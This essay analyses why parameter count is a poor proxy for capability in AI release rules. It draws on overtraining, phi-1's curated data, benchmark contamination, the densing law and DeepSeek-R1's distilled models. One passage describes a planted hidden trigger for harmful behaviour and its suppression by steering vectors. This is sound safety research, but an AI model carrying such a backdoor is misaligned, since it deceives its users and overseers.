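LLaMA-13B was trained on about 77 tokens per parameter, nearly four times the Chinchilla ratio. By Hoffmann and colleagues' reasoning, Meta could have reached the same loss with less training compute by using a bigger model and less text. But their calculation covers only training compute. A model that many people use also costs money every time it answers, and that cost rises with its size.

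Under the corrected formula, a model with about 24 billion parameters trained on about 460 billion tokens would reach LLaMA-13B's predicted loss with the least training compute, 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training LLaMA-13B took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 18% more. But a dense model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so LLaMA-13B needs 26 billion FLOP per token when in use, while the larger model would need 48 billion. This saving makes up for LLaMA-13B's extra training compute after about 550 billion tokens, or around 1.1 billion requests of 500 tokens each.

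Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, did this calculation using real prices as well as compute. They concluded that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But they found that a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimates how much the extra text helps at such extremes, so it may make heavily trained small models look somewhat better than they are.

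Training small models for much longer has since become common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained to make them cheap to run. Anyone who downloads the weights also benefits from the lower running costs. Touvron and colleagues noted that LLaMA-13B runs on a single graphics processor and hoped this would widen access to such models for research.

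### phi-1: filtering the text and writing more of it

A token count does not distinguish a page of good explanation from a page of boilerplate. To test how much this matters, a team at Microsoft trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need*). They argued that most code on the internet is poor teaching material, because much of it depends on other files, sets up menus and constants, or buries the instructive part in badly documented functions.

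The phi team began with 35 billion tokens of public Python code and discussion. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for how much they would teach someone learning to program, and the team used these ratings to train a simple classifier that filtered the rest, leaving about 6 billion tokens. They then had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write just under 1 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks, varying the topic and the intended reader to avoid repetition. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, which the team used for a final round of fine-tuning.

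The usual test for such models was HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with automatic checks. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of them at the first attempt. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a helpful prompt. Google's PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, solved 35.9%. GPT-3.5, which had written the textbooks and exercises, solved 47%, and GPT-4 solved 67%.

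Experiments on a smaller version, with 350 million parameters, show the effect of the data most clearly. On unfiltered code, its score had levelled off at 12.2% by about 200 billion tokens. On filtered code it reached 17.7% after about 75 billion tokens, rising to 20.1% when the team added the textbooks and 45% with the exercises as well. Changing the data at a fixed size raised the score from 12% to 45%, while nearly quadrupling the size with the same data raised it from 45% to 51%. The larger phi model still scored higher, as the same-recipe condition would suggest.

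Training compute would not have ranked phi-1 correctly against StarCoder either. The team trained phi-1 on about eight passes through its small dataset, or 50 billion tokens in total, which took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training StarCoder took more than 200 times as much. But part of phi-1's ability came from GPT-3.5, and the phi-1 figure leaves out the compute that went into GPT-3.5. This weakness matters for the laws that now set thresholds by training compute.

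Phi-1 was also narrower than one might expect from its score. It worked mainly in Python, had less information about uncommon software packages than larger models did, and gave noticeably worse answers when a request contained grammatical mistakes.

### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

The team next tried the method on general language. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5, also with 1.3 billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's Llama2-7B and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna on nearly all of its tests. A version of phi-1.5 trained only on filtered web text used 15% of a well-known web collection and outperformed an existing model of the same size that had trained on all of it.

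By the end of 2024, Microsoft had trained a phi model on a large amount of carefully prepared data. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts its training data at 9.8 trillion tokens, or 700 per parameter. Training took 21 days on 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas phi-1's main training took about four days on eight older chips. By the usual estimate, training phi-4 took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than training Gopher, which has twenty times as many parameters.

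Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that they used synthetic text throughout phi-4's training. Earlier phi models had largely reproduced the abilities of their teacher, GPT-4. Phi-4 substantially surpassed GPT-4 on STEM questions, which the researchers take as evidence that their methods do more than copy a teacher. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes phi-4 as performing comparably to models with 70 billion parameters. Both claims rest mostly on benchmark scores, and phi-4's advantage is greatest on tests of reasoning, so they do not establish that it matches GPT-4 or much larger models in general.

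### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well on a benchmark because it has seen the questions. Developers collect training text from the internet, where public tests circulate, so questions and answers can end up in it by accident. Researchers call this contamination. The phi models drew particular suspicion because another model had written much of their training text, which looked like exam preparation.

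*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for the problem with new questions. The standard test of basic mathematical reasoning was GSM8k, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems. Researchers at the data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems in the same style, without help from any language model. A model that can really do this kind of arithmetic should score about the same on both sets.

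That only works if the two sets are equally hard, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and another model that came out before GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

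Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower in almost every version and size, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Several obscure models near the top of a public leaderboard scored much lower on the new problems, which suggests that their developers had been optimising for the test.

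Memorised questions seem to be only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8k and the size of its drop. One of the worst-affected models showed little sign of having seen the questions. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles a test, or by saving several versions of a model during training and keeping the one that scores best. A search for copied questions would miss both practices, because neither requires test questions in the training text.

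Phi-2, a later member of the family, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. The drop therefore did not restore the ranking by size. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models can have inflated scores and still reason.

### What the phi-1 team's own checks show

Gunasekar and colleagues expected this objection a year before GSM1k and tested phi-1 in two ways. In one, a separate group at Microsoft, which had not seen the exercises or the finished model, wrote 50 unusual programming problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52%, StarCoder 51% and the 350-million-parameter phi model 45%.

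Phi-1 led StarCoder by 17 points on HumanEval but by only one on the new problems. The smaller phi model, which had also led StarCoder on HumanEval, was now behind it. These figures do not support Gunasekar and colleagues' statements that the ranking matched HumanEval's and that phi-1 was again significantly ahead of StarCoder. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 gave partial credit on the new problems, but phi-1's result there is better described as a tie with StarCoder.

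For the other check, the team removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems from the set of 879,500 and retrained the model. The strictest setting removed about 40% of the exercises, including some with only a vague resemblance. The team also split the HumanEval problems by whether the original exercises included a close match.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without similar exercises | StarCoder with a helpful prompt |
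|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match in the exercises | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Without a close match | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

The retrained model still beat StarCoder overall, by 74 problems to 68, so copied problems cannot explain all of phi-1's success. But its whole lead came from problems of a kind the exercises had covered. On the other 48, StarCoder did slightly better than either version of phi-1. The problems with a close match in the exercises were also easier in general, since StarCoder too did better on them than on the rest.

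Good training data let phi-1 match StarCoder, a model twelve times its size, on short Python problems and beat it on the types of problem that phi-1's training exercises taught. The match alone is enough to make parameter count an unreliable measure of capability for release decisions. A developer would have judged phi-1 far less capable than StarCoder from parameter counts alone and far more capable from HumanEval scores alone.

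## The densing law: how fast the size needed for a given score has fallen

Comparisons such as phi-1 with StarCoder show that a small model can match a larger one, but not how quickly the size needed for a given score falls. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) set out to measure that rate in *Densing Law of LLMs*. For each model they estimated an effective parameter size, the number of parameters a fixed reference model would need to reach the same score. A model's capability density is its effective parameter size divided by its actual parameter count. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has an effective parameter size of 12 billion and a density of 3.

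Effective size is therefore density multiplied by parameter count, and parameter count ranks models correctly as long as their densities are equal. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the team started by assuming that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if developers make them by the same process. This assumption is close to the same-recipe condition. If density rises over time, size will not reliably rank models from different dates.

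### From a test score to an effective size

Xiao and colleagues trained six sizes of reference model, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the text behind MiniCPM-3-4B, a compact model from their own research group. They trained each size on several amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted the results to

L = aN^−α + bD^−β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. This resembles the Chinchilla formula without its constant E, but here L is the loss on the answers to test questions, not on general text. Most of the test sets lacked worked solutions, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write reasoning steps and counted those as part of the answer.

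Models this small mostly score no better than guessing, so they can't show how a benchmark score depends on loss. For that step the team used stronger models from the MiniCPM-3 series and fitted an S-shaped curve,

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d,

where S is the score and c, d, γ and l are fitted constants. The curve is flat at both ends because a score can't fall far below guessing or rise above the maximum. The team fitted it on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two much larger ones well.

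Finding a model's effective size means running both formulas backwards. The S-shaped curve converts the model's score into a loss, and the first formula converts that loss into a number of parameters. The first formula also needs an amount of training text, which the team fixed at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

effective size = ((L − bD₀^−β) / a)^(−1/α).

### A doubling about every three and a half months

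The preprint covers 29 open base models (text predictors not yet trained as assistants) released from February 2023, when Meta published the first LLaMA. The scores come from five benchmarks: MMLU, one test of logical reasoning, one of mathematics and two of programming. Xiao and colleagues estimate a density below 0.1 for the first LLaMA and about 3 for Google's Gemma-2-9B and their own MiniCPM-3-4B. A model with 9 billion parameters and a density of 3 has an effective size of 27 billion, while one with 65 billion parameters, the size of the largest LLaMA, has an effective size of 6.5 billion at a density of 0.1.

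They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached so far:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B,

where t is the number of days since LLaMA's release. The slope A was about 0.0073, so the highest density doubled every ln 2/0.0073, or 95 days. The preprint's headline figure of 3.3 months matches a slope rounded to 0.007. The journal version, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025, covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and has a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University. Adding 22 models barely changed the estimate.

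The preprint compares MiniCPM-2.4B, released on 1 February 2024, with Mistral-7B, released four months earlier. The newer model performed about as well with 35% of the parameters, slightly fewer than the 40% the fitted trend predicts. MiniCPM-2.4B is one of the group's own models, so the comparison is a favourable example rather than an independent check.

### What this rate would do to a size limit

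Suppose a rule lets developers release any model with up to 10 billion parameters without further review, and the best such model has a density of 1 when the rule takes effect. Twelve months later, at a doubling time of 3.3 months, the best model under the limit would have a density of 2^(12/3.3), or about 12, and an effective size of about 120 billion parameters. At the journal version's rate, its effective size would be about 110 billion. To keep exempting only models with an effective size of up to 10 billion, the regulator would have to lower the limit to between 0.8 billion and 0.9 billion parameters within the year.

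GPT-2's largest version had about 12 times as many parameters as its smallest, and at this rate density grows by that factor in about 12 months. If a developer began a staged release with the same range of sizes today, the best new model of the smallest size could match the largest version within about a year, whether or not the developer had released that version. Even over the nine months that the GPT-2 release took, density would grow about sixfold.

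This second example applies a rate measured on models from 2023 to 2025 to a hypothetical present-day release, so it does not describe 2019. Xiao and colleagues estimated a slower rate between GPT-3's release in 2020 and ChatGPT's in late 2022. The slope on MMLU was 0.0048, which gives a doubling time of 144 days. At that rate, a twelvefold gain takes about 17 months. They attribute the later acceleration to more investment and the growing number of good open models for researchers to build on.

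### The reference model's trillion tokens

The choice of 1 trillion tokens matters a great deal because many recent models train on far more. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data, noting that LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. A reference model limited to 1 trillion tokens can make up for the missing text only by being bigger, which becomes very inefficient.

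The Chinchilla formula, with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, shows how the problem grows. For each of three models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the table lists the size at which a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters of model trained on 15 trillion tokens | Matching size at 1 trillion tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 23 billion | 2.9 |
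| 70 billion | 1.5 trillion | 21 |
| 405 billion | none | undefined |

The formula treats these three models as trained with the same recipe, so by the team's starting assumption they should have equal density. But density rises with size, and no reference model is large enough to match the 405-billion-parameter model, because the reference model's data term alone exceeds that model's entire avoidable loss. If the reference model were also trained on 15 trillion tokens, all three densities would be 1.

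Xiao and colleagues fitted different constants to a different kind of loss, and Llama-3.1-405B does not have the highest density in their results, so their figures are probably less distorted. Still, an effective size of 23 billion parameters means only that the model matches a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. A current model of that size would usually be better.

The reference curve is also extrapolated far beyond its data. The largest reference model had 828 million parameters and at most about 50 billion training tokens, but the team used the curve at 1 trillion tokens and many billions of parameters. Over that range, a small error in the exponent α has a large effect. If α is 0.35, halving the size term takes about 7 times as many parameters, and if α is 0.25, it takes 16 times as many. With a flatter curve, the same improvement in scores would imply faster growth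 in density.

In a 2026 post about a related paper, the researchers Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law result suspicious, partly because it rests on a family of tiny in-house models. They also say the team did not control for obvious confounders and used statistical tricks that inflate the result's significance, but they left the details for a possible later post.

### Benchmarks and the best model

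The rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They also note the risk that training data contained test questions. Because of that risk, they left out models with assistant training, but many developers now mix material like that used in assistant training into the main training run. The study mostly used scores that developers reported for their own models.

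Inflated scores cause the largest errors in effective size near the top of a benchmark, where the S-shaped curve is flat. If the curve runs from 0% to 100%, an increase from 90% to 95% implies a fall in loss nearly four times as large as an increase from 50% to 55%. A few leaked questions could therefore add a lot to a strong model's effective size.

The law also describes the highest density at each date, so it is a poor guide to a typical model. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models of its time but not among the densest, and most of the pruned or distilled models the team checked were less dense than the originals. A trend through the highest values is also especially sensitive to inflated scores, since one overrated model can hold the record until a denser one appears. For a size limit, however, the densest model is the relevant one, because a single capable model under the limit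 is enough to defeat its purpose.

Benchmark averages can hide differences between abilities, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) finds that recall of obscure facts has not followed the law. Density also doesn't account for how long a model reasons before it answers, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions of the measure use inference compute instead of parameter count.

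Another difficulty is that the density of a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether one counts its total or active parameters. If the model described earlier, with 210 billion total and 18 billion active parameters, had an effective size of 100 billion, its density would be about 0.5 by total count or 5.6 by active count.

### Slower estimates from compute and prices

Other researchers have measured progress by the training compute needed for a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, which imply that this requirement halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it falls faster, by a factor of about six each year, which means it halves every 4.6 months.

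These rates are slower than the densing law's, but they don't necessarily contradict it, because training compute depends on training tokens as well as parameters. If the parameters needed for a score fall twelvefold in a year while the compute needed falls three- to sixfold, the smaller model must train on two to four times as much text. Benjamin and Lawrence object that density might have grown simply because developers spent more compute on small models. The objection is fair if the law is meant to measure improvements in method. It doesn't make a size limit more effective, though, because a model under the limit is just as capable whether its developer used a better method or a longer training run.

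The price of using a model of a given capability has also fallen. Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, while Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, which outperformed it, cost $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold reduction, or nearly thirtyfold a year. They attribute part of this to more efficient software for running models. *The Price of Progress (2025)* finds that prices for frontier models fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year at a given benchmark score, and attributes the fall to competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Because prices depend on more than model size, they are better evidence that the size needed for a given score has fallen than of how fast it has fallen.

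The industry analyst AIMultiple compared 99 models from February 2023 to October 2026 by dividing their benchmark scores directly by the resources they use, including active parameters, training compute and price. Its index rose from 100 in 2023 to 155 in 2024, 715 in 2025 and 1,468 in 2026, or a doubling roughly every nine months. The index is not a re-estimate of the densing law. Test scores have a maximum, so a score divided by resources behaves differently from an effective size, and AIMultiple switched to harder benchmarks partway through.

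A size limit would go out of date quickly even if Xiao and colleagues overestimated the rate by a factor of two. Density would then double every seven months, so the largest effective size under a fixed limit would more than triple in a year and increase tenfold in about two years.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

In 2025 Epoch AI held hardware roughly constant and measured how long small models took to catch up with the best models of any size. It considered open models that fit on the best gaming graphics card of the time. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Both limits assume weights compressed to about half a byte per parameter.

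Epoch fitted one trend to the best small models and another to the best models overall, then measured the average time gap between the two.

| Measure | Average lag of small models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (ratings from users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

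For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond and 84% on MMLU-Pro in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a model from LG AI Research with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% and 82% in July 2025.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this explanation, since user votes are harder to prepare for than a fixed test, but it could also reflect differences in style. Small models were still catching up on LM Arena, gaining about 125 rating points a year while frontier models gained 80. The three shorter lags are not independent, because one comes from a composite index that includes the other two tests.

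The hardware limit also depends on how the model is used. Epoch assumed that a model handles about 8,000 tokens at a time, but some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer and need more than twice as much working memory. By Epoch's figures, that would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, but users who accept slower or worse answers can run models above the limit.

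Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that new capabilities of the best models will probably be widely available without restrictions within a year. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the lags were measured with general benchmarks and user ratings rather than tests of dangerous capability. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* does cover a dangerous capability, finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. But the leading open model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, has 753 billion parameters and would take up about 400 gigabytes even when compressed, more than twelve times the memory of an RTX 5090.

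Ahmad Osman predicted in a 2026 talk, summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months later. GLM-5.2 shares its base model with GLM-5.3, so reaching Epoch's limit of 40 billion parameters would require a 19-fold reduction. At the densing law's journal rate, that would take about 15 months. Osman called his forecast conservative, but both the 18-month and 15-month estimates assume that small models will keep improving as quickly as they did between 2023 and 2025.

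## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and a proposal to cap releases by size

The forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will soon fit on a gaming graphics card depends on developers being able to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one. Distillation is the most direct way to do this. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and of six much smaller models distilled from it. R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores for R1 and all six distilled models, which show how much of R1's ability the distilled models kept with far fewer parameters.

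### How R1 learned to reason, and how the students copied it

DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward r, based on whether it was correct and in the right format, and training weighted the answer by its advantage:

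advantage = (r − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Ignoring format, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely. An early version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Its answers also became much longer because it had learned to check its work and try other approaches.

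DeepSeek did not repeat this process for the students. It had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each problem in a large set, and kept only those that were correct and readable. This produced about 600,000 samples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. Another 200,000, on tasks such as writing and translation, came largely from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. The company then fine-tuned six existing open models on all 800,000 samples: four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) identifies the Qwen models as version 2.5 and the smaller Llama model as version 3.1.

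In an older form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which requires close access to the teacher. R1's students learned only from finished text, so anyone able to collect similar text could have trained them without R1's weights.

The fine-tuning also took little compute. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each and total 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 4,000 times as much. As with phi-1, the student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher.

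### What the students scored

| Model | Parameters | Share of R1's parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 100% | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 10.4% | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 4.8% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 2.1% | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 1.2% | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
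| Qwen student | 7 billion | 1.0% | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 0.2% | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | – | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student has less than a twentieth of R1's parameters but came within about 7 points of it on AIME and 3 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The gap on GPQA's science questions was wider. The contrast was sharper for the smallest student, which beat GPT-4o by nearly 20 points on AIME but scored 16 points lower on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. The students probably lagged more on GPQA because science questions require knowledge that the training samples, mostly mathematics and code, did not supply.

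DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperforms the best closed models, but it does so only in mathematics and only against models that don't reason at length. OpenAI's o1, which does reason at length, scored 79.2% on AIME. GPT-4o also used far less computation per answer. On one set of competition problems it wrote 711 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as R1. More computation alone would not have closed the gap, though. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only to 13.4%.

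Among the four Qwen students, the larger model always did better. Size was less informative between families. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is more than twice the size of the largest Qwen student, but their scores on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics test, differed by 2.6 points, which is less than one problem. All six students were trained on the same material, so the difference between families probably comes from the models DeepSeek started with.

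### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

DeepSeek also tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could learn to reason this well without distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. The distilled model also led by 94.3% to 91.6% on MATH-500, by 62.1% to 55.0% on GPQA, and by 57.2% to 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

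The advantage formula suggests one reason. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve it. This will often happen to a weak model on hard questions, whereas a student in distillation always has a correct solution to copy.

DeepSeek's early experiments are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter dense model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and both models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked well on models with 32 billion parameters or more. It later had some success with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard assistant version. The distilled 7-billion-parameter student, built on a newer Qwen model,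 scored 55.5%.

Size thus seems to matter more for discovering a good way of reasoning than for using one that a larger model has already found. DeepSeek similarly concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. For a release rule, a distilled model's parameter count therefore indicates little about its reasoning ability unless the model it was distilled from is also known.

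### Why distillation can still lower density

Xiao and colleagues viewed distillation less favourably. Of the five pruned or distilled models they checked, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher capability density than the larger model it came from.

This is compatible with the R1 results because the starting points were different. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the compressed models had too little training to reach their best density. DeepSeek's students started as complete open models that their developers had already trained at length. DeepSeek removed no parameters from them, so any improvement in their scores raised their density.

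R1's students also differed in what they copied. A general-purpose compressed model has to preserve its parent's full range of abilities, including its factual knowledge, whereas R1's students mainly learned how to work through problems with checkable answers. Xiao and colleagues used broader tests, including MMLU, and their study would have excluded R1's students because it considered only base models. The students' long answers would not have lowered their density, because density does not account for inference compute.

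A teacher model can also be too large for its student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) reports that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's, so a teacher larger than that can produce a worse student. The evidence comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and an extension to 7 billion. The finding may not apply to R1's distilled models, which were fine-tuned on selected solutions.

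Low density does not make a model harmless. A student with 5% of the teacher's parameters and 80% of the teacher's density has 4% of the teacher's effective size. If the teacher's effective size is 10 trillion parameters, the student's is still 400 billion.

### The proposal for small "analog" models

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose making distilled releases compulsory. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish the weights of an "analog", a small model of similar design that it trained on the same data and then distilled from the large one. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's parameters. The laboratory would have to release it within one to three months of deploying the large model, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it.

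The proposal is meant to help safety research without forcing companies to give away their main product. Outside researchers cannot examine the inner workings of a closed model, but they could examine its analog and pass on what they learn. Upadhyay and colleagues point to Meta's LLaMA models, which they say appear in more than 60 peer-reviewed studies of safety testing, defences and related subjects.

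Their case depends on whether methods developed on small models work on large ones, and there is some good evidence that they do. They cite experiments on steering vectors by Narmeen Oozeer, one of the paper's authors, and others. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The team planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. When they translated the vector for use in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. Andrew Lee and colleagues moved vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Both experiments cost less than $80 in computing time.

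The largest jump in model size in these experiments was eightfold, while the proposal requires methods to transfer to models 20 to 200 times larger. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the research is young and that some behaviours of frontier models may not appear in small ones. An analog would still be useful for studying the behaviours it shares with the frontier model.

They also estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement for identical training data, because they allow only 5,700 chip-hours for the main training run. Training a model of that size on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take an A100 about 630,000 hours at full rated speed, and a chip three times as fast about 210,000. At their hourly price, the faster chip would cost $2.6 million. A frontier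 laboratory could easily afford that, so the proposal is still practical, but an analog trained on the full data would be much more capable than one trained for 5,700 chip-hours.

### What the size cap would let through

Upadhyay and colleagues expect the size cap to limit misuse partly because a small analog cannot do everything the frontier model can. They also want a security evaluation before release and, where appropriate, output filtering. But they offer no evidence that a model at 5% of the frontier model's size would be safe, and one of their own arguments suggests it would not be. To show that analogs would be faithful, they claim that techniques such as distillation can compress trillion-parameter models with less than 2% loss of capability. If that were generally true, the cap would hardly limit misuse.

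Judging by R1's distilled models, the real loss seems to be larger than 2% but often modest. Five per cent of R1's 671 billion parameters is 33.6 billion, so the 32-billion-parameter distilled model would have qualified as an analog by size. It kept 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA, so a model can be 95% smaller and still keep most of the original's performance on difficult problems. These benchmarks test reasoning and science rather than dangerous capability, so the scores do not show that the smaller model was too dangerous to release.

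The cap also rises with the size of the frontier model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026 and called K3 the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). A cap of five per cent of K3's total parameters would be 140 billion. A dense analog of that size would use more parameters per token than K3 and would be more than four times as large as R1's 32-billion-parameter student. If the cap applied to active parameters instead, the limit would be 5.2 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues do not specify which count to use, although the choice changes the limit for K3 by a factor of 27.

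Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance. The range from 0.5% to 5% is wide so that companies can keep the size of their frontier models secret. An analog with 8 billion parameters could belong to a frontier model with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion, so only an auditor with access to the large model could confirm that the analog was within the limits. As with any limit on size, the models allowed would become more capable as density rises.

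Output filtering would offer little protection once the weights were public. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions covering subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. With the company's external filter, 8.5% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 25.2% without it. DeepSeek runs the filter separately from the model, as part of its own service, so anyone who downloads R1 has to build their own filter, which a person planning to misuse the model would not do.

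### What a cap on capability would need instead

A cap on capability would have to set absolute limits, because a student that keeps 30% of a very capable teacher's ability may be more dangerous than one that keeps 90% of a harmless teacher's. Regulators would need to decide which abilities matter, such as attacking software or helping to make a biological weapon, and what level of each is acceptable in a model that nobody can withdraw after release. They would also have to compare the student with available open models, because a student no better than those adds little risk.

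Testers would then have to measure the student itself, after trying to make it as capable as possible. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its students' training, although it expected that adding it could substantially improve them. Anyone who downloaded the weights was free to add it. The students also improved with more inference compute. When the 32-billion-parameter student answered each AIME question 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, its score rose from 72.6% to 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for single answers. The same procedure raised the smallest student's score from 28.9% to 52.7%. A test that allowed only one short attempt would underestimate both students.

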